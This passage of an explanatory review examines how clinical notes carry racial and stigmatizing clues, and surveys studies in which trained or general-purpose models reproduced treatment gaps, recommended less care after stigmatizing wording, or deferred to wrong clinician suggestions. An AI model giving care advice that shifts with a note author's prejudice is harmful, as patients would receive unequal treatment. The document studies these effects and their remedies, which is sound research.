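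Models can also look for errors in notes. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that models' corrections were close to clinicians' for straightforward mistakes in diagnosis or treatment, but differed more when the answer depended on context. An old copied diagnosis probably requires context to correct, because it can look reasonable in any single note. Some copied errors should be easier to catch. A model that also received the drug orders could detect that nobody had ordered the heparin that doctors pasted into the plan for four days. There may be no such record for checking a false diagnosis from 2019.

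## Do prediction models learn unequal treatment from notes?

Researchers and hospitals train models on notes to predict events, such as death or readmission, and decisions, such as an insurer's refusal to pay (one of Lang1's test questions). A model that learns to predict people's decisions also learns any unfairness in those decisions. Experiments have shown that models can infer a patient's race from notes that never mention it, and that a model trained on such notes can reproduce a racial gap in treatment that researchers planted in the data. The evidence that stigmatizing language makes predictions worse for Black patients is much weaker.

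### Race in notes that never mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied 4.2 million nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,000 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. All had described themselves as Black or White. The researchers deleted the words "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". They also deleted from the New York notes any area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could reveal a patient's race.

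They then trained several models to tell Black patients from White ones using the remaining text. The best model combined two fairly simple methods that count words and ignore their order. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is chance, and stayed above 0.7 in every ward and patient group they tested. An earlier attempt on MIMIC notes reached only 0.62, but it grouped all non-White patients together.

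The researchers looked at which words the models relied on. The table gives some of the strongest.

| Words | Pointed to | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| "sickle", "asthma", "hypertension", "obese" | Black | These conditions are more common among Black patients |
| "baptist", "bible" | Black | Religion |
| "russian", "kosher", "hebrew" | White | Language and religion |
| "reddened", "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale", "rash" | White | Nurses may notice these signs less often on dark skin |
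| "husband", "spouse" | White | Partly marriage rates |
| "difficult", "demanding" | Black | Partly veins that are hard to find, partly opinions of the patient |

The diseases are clinically legitimate, because a model that predicts kidney failure needs information about high blood pressure. The words about skin are more worrying, because there is no medical reason for Black patients to have fewer bruises. Intensive care patients often can't move, so redness that a nurse misses may be the start of a pressure sore. Adam and colleagues can't show from the notes that nurses missed anything, but they think the possibility should be studied separately.

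A model like theirs would probably rate the invented cellulitis patient as slightly more likely to be White, because his note mentions redness. The template's "skin without redness or rash" would have the same effect, since a model that only counts words ignores the "without".

Differences in marriage rates don't fully explain why "husband" appears more often in White patients' notes. Among married women in the Boston data, the word appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14% of White patients and 22% of Black patients. "Difficult" appeared for 24.9% of White patients and 27.9% of Black patients. Some of that gap comes from "difficult stick", a term for a patient whose veins are hard to find, but "very difficult" was also more common for Black patients. In one test, adding a sentence that called a patient's mother "loving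 and caring" changed a language model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

### Could doctors do the same?

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients, to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

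This comparison is less fair to the doctors than it looks. The researchers chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so the model would also have scored about 50% on these ten. The best model used all of a patient's notes, while the doctors had one note per patient. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that a doctor who checks a single note is unlikely to notice that it contains clues to race.

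### A treatment gap planted in the data

To test whether these clues matter, the researchers combined real Boston notes with an invented treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly labeled half of them as having a condition, such as acute pain, that called for the treatment. Among patients who needed it, they assigned the treatment more often to White patients than to Black patients, for example 80% versus 70%. They then trained a simple model to predict who got the treatment, using the notes with race words removed and whether the patient had the condition.

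The model reproduced part of the gap in the data. When that gap was 10 percentage points, the model recommended the treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often. When it was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10 points.

The loss function explains why. Suppose a patient needs the treatment, and the words in the notes imply a probability p that the patient is Black. Among past patients with similar notes, the share who received the treatment was

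share treated = 0.7 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.1 × p

The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals this share, as with the radiologists' "unchanged from prior". The model predicts 71% for a patient whose notes suggest a 90% chance of being Black, and 79% for one whose notes suggest a 10% chance. If that chance averages 65% for Black patients and 35% for White patients, the model's average predictions for the two groups differ by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 points, about the same as in the simulation. The better the text separates the two groups, the more of the original gap the model repeats.

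The simulation demonstrates the effect clearly but doesn't predict its size in a hospital. Only the patient's condition and race influenced who got the treatment, whereas real prescriptions also depend on age, allergies, other drugs and much else in the notes. The planted gaps were plausible, though. Adam and colleagues cite research in which Black patients in emergency departments were about 30% less likely than White patients to receive painkillers for acute pain. If 60% of White patients received them, the gap would be 18 percentage points.

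### Unequal accuracy

A model that predicts deaths can't copy unfair decisions as directly, because a death is not a clinician's opinion. It can still be less accurate for some patients than for others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Hurtful Words* with a BERT-type model that they trained further on MIMIC-III notes. They used it for 57 predictions, covering deaths in hospital and many diagnoses, and compared recall (the share of true cases the model found) between groups.

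Recall for Black patients differed significantly from that of another group in 5 of the 57 tasks, and was better in only one of them. For Hispanic patients, it differed significantly in 7 tasks and was worse in all of them. With 57 tests, about three significant differences would be expected by chance, so the result for Black patients is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained significant under a stricter statistical test. Significant differences were far more common by insurance than by race. Recall for patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, differed in 33 tasks and was better in 28 of them.

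The study's best-known example is a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent". The model predicted that staff sent him to hospital when the sentence described him as white, and to prison when it described him as black. That model, SciBERT, had trained on scientific articles, not clinical notes, so the example is not evidence of what models learn from notes.

The better evidence about notes concerns gender. The model was tested on sentences about eight topics, including diabetes and addiction. Before training on notes, it favoured one gender's pronouns for two of the topics. Afterwards it did so for seven, mostly in favour of men. High blood pressure is about equally common in men and women, but 56% of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned it were men, and the model learned that imbalance.

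### Removing stigmatizing words before training

In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied stigmatizing language directly. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on MIMIC-III notes to predict whether a patient would die during the intensive care stay. They counted a note as stigmatizing if it contained any of 33 terms, mostly from Himmelstein and colleagues' list. By this definition, 21.5% of notes were stigmatizing.

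One example is a man who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he came round. He later died. The table gives the model's predicted probability of death after the researchers changed his note.

| Note | No race stated | "Caucasian" added | "African American" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "combative" | 48.2% | 48.2% | 32.4% |
| With "combative" masked | 59.8% | 61.1% | 63.6% |

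Describing the patient as African American cut his predicted risk by about 16 points, but only when the note included the word "combative." This is one patient, and "combative" may be medical information here, since confusion and aggression are common after a head injury.

The researchers then added similar sentences to every test note. The model flagged 46.3% of the deaths with the notes unchanged, 46.0% when each note called the patient Caucasian and 40.6% when it called the patient African American. Stating that a patient was Black made the model miss more deaths. Adding a history of drug abuse to the sentence lowered the shares to 41.4% for patients described as Caucasian and 36.6% for those described as African American. This stigmatizing phrase did not widen the gap between the two descriptions, which was 5.3 points without it and 4.8 points with it.

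Next, they removed the listed words and trained the model again. They also tried removing only the listed words written by the best-connected clinicians. To identify these clinicians, they built a network linking any two who had treated the same patient, and selected those whose links added up to more than the average. They theorized that clinicians who know their colleagues well write less guardedly, so their stigmatizing words carry less information about the patient. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for models that used notes from the first 24 hours.

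| Training notes | White patients | Black patients | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 64.11 | 61.14 | 2.97 |
| All listed words removed | 63.78 | 63.73 | 0.05 |
| Only central clinicians' listed words removed | 64.04 | 68.71 | −4.67 |

Removing every listed word nearly closed the gap and hardly changed overall accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer the strategy in the last row because it gave an overall F1 score 0.37 points higher than removing all the words did. But it leaves a larger gap than the original one, now in favour of Black patients, which shouldn't happen if the method worked by removing prejudice.

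### How much does the result prove?

Chance could explain much of it. Adam and colleagues found 2,014 Black adults in the same database. If about 9.5% of them died, the overall rate in Liu, Wang and colleagues' data, there would be roughly 190 deaths, with about 40 in a test set containing a fifth of the patients. Correctly predicting one more or one fewer of those 40 would change the share of deaths caught by 2.5 percentage points. The published scores have no error margins.

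Training a model twice on the same data can also give different fairness gaps, because training starts from random numbers. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports that one language model's fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across such reruns, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. That model classified toxic comments, not patients, but the same caution applies to any comparison based on a single run.

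Which group a model appears to serve better can also depend on the score. In the model trained on the notes as written, F1 was lower for Black patients than for White patients, but accuracy was higher, at 92.2% compared with 89.8%. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman and Hashem, 2026) compared several methods for making death predictions on MIMIC-IV fairer and found that a method could look good or bad depending on the score. Averages for a whole racial group also hid differences between the smaller groups within it.

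The word list is another weakness because it includes terms that can be neutral, such as "compliant", "adherent", "user", "habit" and "narcotics". The researchers dropped "control" and "failure" but kept "compliance", which in notes about patients on ventilators can mean how easily the lungs stretch. Most of the matches concerned drug or alcohol use, which affects a patient's chance of survival whatever words the doctor chooses, so the experiment removed medical information along with the stigma.

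Removing the same number of random words before training would have been a useful control. Liu, Wang and colleagues deleted random words only from the test notes of a model that was already trained. That changed almost nothing, while deleting the listed words raised the share of deaths flagged from 57.3% to 58.3%. So the listed words have a small effect.

The notes also came from MIMIC-III, so they are old and from a single hospital. Most large studies find more stigmatizing language in notes about Black patients, but the difference here was small (24.2% compared with 22.4% for White patients). No one appears to have repeated the retraining experiment on newer notes, at another hospital or with a larger model.

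### Evidence from newer models

Newer studies support the finding that notes contain clues to race. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MIMIC-IV discharge notes from equal numbers of patients in five racial groups. A classifier that used the average of the model's internal numbers for each note identified the patient's recorded race about 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another classifier was right about 30% of the time, both on summaries the model wrote and on summaries doctors wrote. The clues are weaker here than in Adam and colleagues' study, but the model read only the first 1,024 tokens of each input and the classifiers had to choose among five groups.

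Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined two of Google's open Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature in each model responded to the words "African American" in discharge summaries, and also to mentions of cocaine use, jail and gunshot wounds. Although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, this feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

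When the researchers strengthened the feature, the share of patients whom the models rated as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. Strengthening a matching feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

These are general-purpose models, so they may have picked up the association from ordinary web text. The method is also designed to exaggerate the association, and the results were more mixed when the researchers simply stated a patient's race. On questions about pain treatment, the smaller model favoured Black patients. Huang and colleagues tested a separate question, how such models respond to a stigmatizing note.

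Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, concludes that most of the bias in ClinicalBERT's predictions comes from the model itself rather than from clinicians' notes. The study inserted different races and genders into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and measured the probabilities ClinicalBERT gave to words. Of the 32 significant differences from the predictions for White men, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

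The word counts are too small to support that. Every published rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, and several are zero, which suggests that they are based on only a few occurrences. The mismatch also has a simpler explanation. If notes seldom state a patient's race, a model has little chance to learn a link between the words "Black" and "refused", however often "refused" appears in Black patients' notes. In Adam and colleagues' study, the clues to race were words like "asthma" and "reddened", which Soetan's test doesn't measure.

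Which group is disadvantaged also depends on the data. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared several models on two collections of clinical text. In one, most patients were Black, and the models mildly favoured Black patients. In the other, MIMIC-IV, Asian patients fared worst, and the model that did best for other groups was no better than guessing for Asian patients.

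### Why deleting race is not enough

Deleting the words for race from notes leaves many weak clues to a patient's race, which a model can combine. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, so finding it multiplies the odds that a patient is Black by 27.9/24.9, or 1.12, a ratio no human reader would notice. About one patient in ten was Black, so the starting odds were 1 to 9. Twenty independent clues of this strength would multiply the odds by 1.12²⁰, or about 9.6, and make them roughly even. Real clues overlap, so a model would need more than twenty, but a patient's notes can contain thousands of words.

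Adam and colleagues deleted more words. Without the common skin words, the AUC for predicting race from the Boston notes fell from 0.83 to 0.76, and without the 25 words most predictive of each race it fell to 0.73. A developer could delete even more, but some of the most predictive words are names of diseases, and a model without them would be worse at medicine.

Hiding race or gender inside the model has not worked well either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained their model against a second one that predicted the patient's gender from the first model's internal numbers. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell only from 13 to 9, and a new classifier could still recover gender. Liu, Qu and colleagues used a similar method for race. Recognition of race fell to about chance from the one set of internal numbers they targeted, but stayed at about 32% from the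 averaged numbers. Ahsan and Wallace switched off every race-related feature they could find, which changed the models' answers to realistic clinical questions by less than 3%. They suspect that race is entangled with medical concepts in these tasks.

Even perfect deletion would solve only part of the problem. In the treatment simulation it would close the gap, because the model would give every eligible patient the same 75%. It would not help if nurses record redness less often on dark skin, because deletion cannot restore observations that were never recorded. A hospital that deleted race from its records altogether could also no longer check whether its model treats patients equally.

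What a model is trained to predict can matter more than the wording of the notes. Adam and colleagues describe a widely used program that picked patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It referred far fewer Black patients than equally sick White patients because the health system had spent less on Black patients. The program never used race, so removing race from its inputs could not have fixed the disparity.

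## Does a note's wording change a model's medical advice?

A single biased note can change a general-purpose model's medical advice, even if the model never trained on that hospital's notes. Suppose the cellulitis patient's doctor loads the chart into an AI assistant and asks what to give for pain. The chart includes "Claims pain is 9/10, wants oxycodone" along with the blood results and the size of the red area. In experiments, models advised less treatment after reading wording like this than after reading a neutral note about the same patient. In other experiments, doctors often followed a model's wrong advice. All of these studies used test settings, and none followed real patients.

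### Nine models and four invented patients

Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the most direct test in May 2026. They used nine general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and the open models Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote notes on four invented patients with conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no scan or blood test can confirm).

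For each patient, the team wrote a neutral note and up to 21 stigmatizing replacements for its words and sentences, seven of each kind (doubt, blame and maligning). They made 15 versions. One was neutral, five contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 replacements drawn from all three kinds, and nine contained 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single kind. Vital signs and laboratory results were the same in every version.

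The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 128 demographic variants of each version. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so in those notes the researchers varied sexual orientation instead, by mentioning a partner. This came to 1,920 prompts per condition for each model, or about 69,000 in all.

In each prompt, the model had to choose one of four treatments, listed in random order. The table shows the choices and the points the researchers gave each one.

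| Points | Sickle cell pain | Knee pain with obesity | Cirrhosis | Fibromyalgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Continue the current plan | Stress the importance of following treatment | Stress the importance of following treatment |
| 50 | Morphine, 4 mg | Order an MRI scan | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid | Also offer pregabalin, a pain drug |
| 50 | Hydromorphone, 1 mg | Refer to a surgeon | Also refer for transplant evaluation | Also complete forms for changes at work |
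| 100 | Hydromorphone, 4 mg | Both of the above | Both of the above | Both of the above |

If a model chose the 100-point answer for every variant of the neutral note but the 50-point answer for half the variants of a stigmatizing note, its score would be 25 points lower on the stigmatizing note.

Huang and colleagues also had each model fill in a ten-item questionnaire as if it were the patient's clinician. The items include how much the clinician likes the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort.

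### What one sentence did

All nine models chose less care on average after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence caused a statistically significant shift, and more sentences caused a larger one. Doubt lowered the treatment scores most, followed by blame and maligning. Care fell most for the fibromyalgia patient and least for the sickle cell patient. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia offers few objective findings to offset a doubtful tone, while standard protocols may partly protect patients with sickle cell pain.

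Qwen and DeepSeek changed their choices most and GLM-5.0 least. Some models barely changed their choices for some conditions. The paper shows the sizes of these shifts only in charts.

The questionnaire scores fell sharply for every model and every condition, and blame lowered them most. The researchers conclude that stigmatizing text harms a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment choice is fair. That goes beyond the evidence, because they measured only the models' answers, not their internal numbers. Some of the drop is also reasonable, since a clinician who read that a patient swears at nurses would expect him to be more frustrating to care for.

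The 128 variants differ only in demographic details, so the significance tests show that the shift doesn't depend on the patient's name or age. Whether it would appear in other notes is uncertain, because the test used only four stories. The researchers also picked the single sentence at random from a pool that included both mild and harsh wording, so we can't tell whether the word "claims" alone would cause the shift.

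### Did only the wording change?

The stigmatizing notes were meant to differ from the neutral ones only in tone, but some replacements also changed the information. The table gives four examples, slightly shortened.

| Condition | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | has remained abstinent from alcohol for 18 months | claims to have remained abstinent for 18 months | A fact became the patient's own report |
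| Cirrhosis | appears fatigued | appears fatigued and irritable | A symptom appeared |
| Sickle cell disease | had difficulty getting to a recent appointment | no-showed for his last appointment | The reason disappeared |
| Sickle cell disease | seems distressed | has been cussing at nurse | An event appeared |

Irritability can be an early sign that a failing liver is affecting the brain, and a transplant team will want to know whether anyone has confirmed that the patient stopped drinking. If a model changes its answer because of these details, part of the change may be medically justified.

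This can't explain the whole result, because many of the doubt replacements add nothing medical. "Still has 10/10 pain" and "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" give the same score, yet doubt lowered treatment the most. The experiment did not include a version of each note reworded without stigma, which would have shown how much any rewording changes these models' advice.

### Is more care better care?

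The scoring gives the most points to the most care, which is debatable for at least two of the patients. Hydromorphone is six or seven times as strong as morphine by weight, so the 100-point dose for sickle cell pain is equivalent to about 27 mg of morphine, compared with 4 to 7 mg for the two 50-point doses. The patient already takes 200 mg of long-acting oxycodone a day, so he can tolerate a far higher opioid dose than most people. But the note also says he is sleeping and not keeping his oxygen mask on, and a careful doctor might start lower. For the patient with three months of knee pain, a doctor could reasonably try more physical therapy before ordering both a scan and a surgical opinion.

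Models may also recommend too much care to begin with. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. If the nine models in the Johns Hopkins experiment also recommend too much care, a stigmatizing note might sometimes move their advice closer to what a physician would choose. Huang and colleagues did not ask physicians to answer the same questions, so their experiment can't rule this out. It does show that models gave different advice for patients with the same test results depending on how the note's author described them, which is a problem whichever advice is right.

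The answer choices given to a model also affect its advice. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, asked four models how much hydrocodone, an opioid, to prescribe for ten invented patients after surgery. An expert had judged one week's supply correct in every case. When the choices were one week or four, GPT-5.4 chose one week 86% of the time. When the researchers added "two weeks" and "none of the above", the share fell to 59% for the same patients. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the choices were the same for neutral and stigmatizing notes, so they can't have created the difference, but a different list could have made it larger or smaller.

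### Stated race against implied doubt

The wording of the note had a much larger effect on the nine models than the patient's stated race, gender or age. Roy and colleagues also found that demographic differences were small compared with the effect of the answer list. The exception was an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose dosage choices differed significantly between demographic groups when it worked without medical guidelines.

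Studies disagree on whether models treat demographic groups fairly. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and type of insurance in their diagnoses, treatment plans and assessments of patients' needs. So it is too early to conclude that current models are fair when a prompt states the patient's group.

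Clinicians express more doubt in notes about Black patients, so a model whose advice changed in response to that doubt would treat racial groups unequally even if it ignored stated race. The average gap would probably be small because explicit doubt is rare in notes, but the effect on an individual patient could last for years if doctors keep copying the doubtful phrase forward.

### Tone, voice and source

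Several other experiments have changed how a case is described while trying to keep the medical facts the same. None used stigmatizing language, but they help explain the Johns Hopkins result.

For their comparison with physicians, Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite patients' accounts in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, or change or remove the patient's gender. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. The emotional tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and that of the open model Qwen2.5 by 16.

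The rewriting could have altered the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of rewriting, and the two worst models lost 13 and 14, while Google's MedGemma lost only 1.3. Selecting these cases guarantees that physicians look stable, so the results are best read as showing that models changed their answers where physicians saw no reason to. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had similarly found that models change their treatment recommendations more than clinicians do when only gender or style changes.

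These rewritten accounts often led the models to recommend even more unnecessary care, while stigmatizing phrases led them to recommend less care. Rewording therefore doesn't reduce the care models recommend in general. This makes the Johns Hopkins result more convincing, since stigmatizing wording moved all nine models in the same direction.

The source of a statement also affects how much it influences a model. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the evidence about a case, then suggested the same wrong diagnosis, attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. On one set of skin cases, the models' final accuracy was 61.0% after a layperson's suggestion and 34.1% after a clinician's. A control with GPT-5-mini changed only the description of the source, and the clinician's version still did more harm. When GPT-5-mini dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong one after a clinician's suggestion,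 the new diagnosis matched the suggestion 87.9% of the time.

This may explain why a clinician's doubt influences models so strongly. "Claims" and "insists" attribute a statement to the patient alone, while the note author's scepticism carries a clinician's authority. The same tendency would make models less likely to reject an old copied diagnosis, because a doctor signed every copy. Both ideas are guesses, since *ROUNDS* tested suggestions in a conversation, not statements in a chart.

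*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on 1,000 medical exam questions. A model first retold each case in a clinical voice, in the voice of a patient with money and work troubles, and in a patient voice shaped by family and tradition. The average error rate was 36.5% with the clinical voice and 46.2% with the two patient voices.

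One case concerned a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version mentioned "no hallucinations", while the patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. Given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The models seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and missed that the patient denied seeing them.

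The patient versions were also longer, and the model that wrote them used a setting that makes text more random. Singh and colleagues tested whether length or added details accounted for the gap and found that neither did, but they don't claim that voice is the only cause.

### Longer reasoning and rewriting

In the main runs of the Johns Hopkins experiment, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning (the text a model can write for itself before it answers) or set it to the minimum. Doctors may well use assistants that reason for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since then, which might react more or less to wording.

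Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. The first was to set reasoning to high or maximum. This reduced the shift in treatment choices but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. For Gemini's advice on the cirrhosis patient, the benefit nearly vanished when the number of phrases was highest. Since the team tested only these models, the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning would help a model that was less affected.

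The second remedy was to have the same model rewrite the note in neutral language before it chose a treatment. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the questionnaire scores much.

The researchers' explanation is that models can't reliably recognize stigmatizing phrases that still influence them. Another possibility is that no rewriter could have recovered the neutral note. A model can change "no-showed for his last appointment" to "missed his last appointment", but it can't know that the patient had trouble getting there. Counting the stigmatizing phrases left in the rewritten notes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

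Singh and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For the 11 models that could follow the procedure, they measured how many points accuracy fell with the patient voices.

| Remedy | Accuracy lost with patient voices |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points |
| Reasoning step by step | 9.0 points |
| Instruction to ignore how the patient speaks | 8.5 points |
| Both of the above | 7.7 points |
| Rewriting the account as a clinical note first | 4.7 points |

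Rewriting halved the loss by raising accuracy on the patients' accounts by 3.9 points. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for every voice, but most of the gap remained.

Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Singh's retellings kept all the original facts, so a model could reconstruct a good clinical note from them, whereas some of the stigmatizing notes left out the patient's reasons. Singh's study also used small models and scored them on correct exam answers rather than the amount of care they recommended. Together, the results suggest that rewriting works when the information is complete and only the style is a problem.

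Rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically about eight years off. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, test result or drug dose missing from the original. In the rewrites the researchers audited, each clinically relevant invented detail lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues advise keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician, which seems essential for any hospital that tries such rewriting.

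### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

A model's advice affects patients only if someone acts on it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, studied this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and assigned his race and religion at random.

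Some participants also received advice from a language model, GPT-2. The researchers deliberately biased one version, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest the police far more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to get police help or a flag that only marked the call for risk of violence. The table shows the odds ratios for clinicians' decisions to call the police, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

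| What clinicians received | Black compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendations | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Without AI, the clinicians showed no significant bias. When the AI gave biased recommendations, both clinicians and members of the public called the police significantly more often for Black and Muslim men. When it gave biased flags, the differences were not significant.

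The advantage of flags over recommendations is less certain for race than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence interval for Black men runs from 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, so the two overlap substantially. The evidence that flags influence clinicians less is stronger. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87). Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (1.57), so they weren't ignoring flags altogether.

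An assistant that lists relevant facts may therefore be safer than one that recommends a drug, but its choice of facts matters too. If it flagged "possible drug seeking", the doctor would read a stigmatizing phrase just before deciding on pain relief.

Later studies looked at wrong advice in general. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted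 the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. After a short run of correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

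In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not prevent this.

### Links to sources can make wrong advice more persuasive

AI assistants in hospitals commonly link to their sources as a safeguard. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors respond to such links. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI answer and the medical texts it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

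The harm was concentrated in cases where the AI was wrong but at least one of its citations seemed to support its answer. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so support was not assigned at random. The wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions.

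Stigmatizing notes could easily create this situation. Suppose a model advises against a transplant referral because the patient is "noncompliant with his diuretics" and links to the note. The doctor finds the phrase in a colleague's signed text, so the advice looks well supported. The link shows that someone wrote "noncompliant", but not whether the patient could have reached the pharmacy. Chanda and colleagues tested links to medical literature, but nobody seems to have run the same test with links to a patient's chart.

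The doctor may also have read the note already. Stigmatizing wording makes human readers treat pain less aggressively too, so the note could sway the doctor and the model in the same direction. The model's answer would then seem to confirm the doctor's impression.

### Evidence from hospitals

None of these experiments took place during real care. The 2026 simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of AI-assisted physicians have used written cases or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient might catch bad advice by asking another question, examining the leg again or calling the pharmacy, but might skip all of these with ten notes to finish.

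Such wording appears in notes from working systems, where a model could read it. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 note sections drafted by ambient AI scribes, which record a visit and write it up, with the versions that clinicians finalized. At least one stigmatizing term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. The researchers identified terms by matching words against a list, so these shares probably include some harmless uses. The study did not measure the wording's effect on care.

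None of these studies measured harm to patients from a deployed system that reacted to a note's wording, and the usual figures from hospitals wouldn't reveal such harm. For example, clinicians at Stanford agreed with most of the hospice flags they rated, but a clinician and a model that had read the same slanted note could agree and both be wrong.

A hospital could test for this effect with tools it already has. Clinicians could take a sample of charts with stigmatizing phrases and write neutral versions that keep every fact. The hospital could then give its own assistant both versions, with the question the doctor originally asked. The difference between the answers would show how much the wording matters in that system. Comparing the answer to the original chart with what the doctor then ordered would show whether the advice could have affected the patient's care, but not whether the doctor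 would have ordered the same thing without it.

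## What happens when AI writes the notes that AI later reads?

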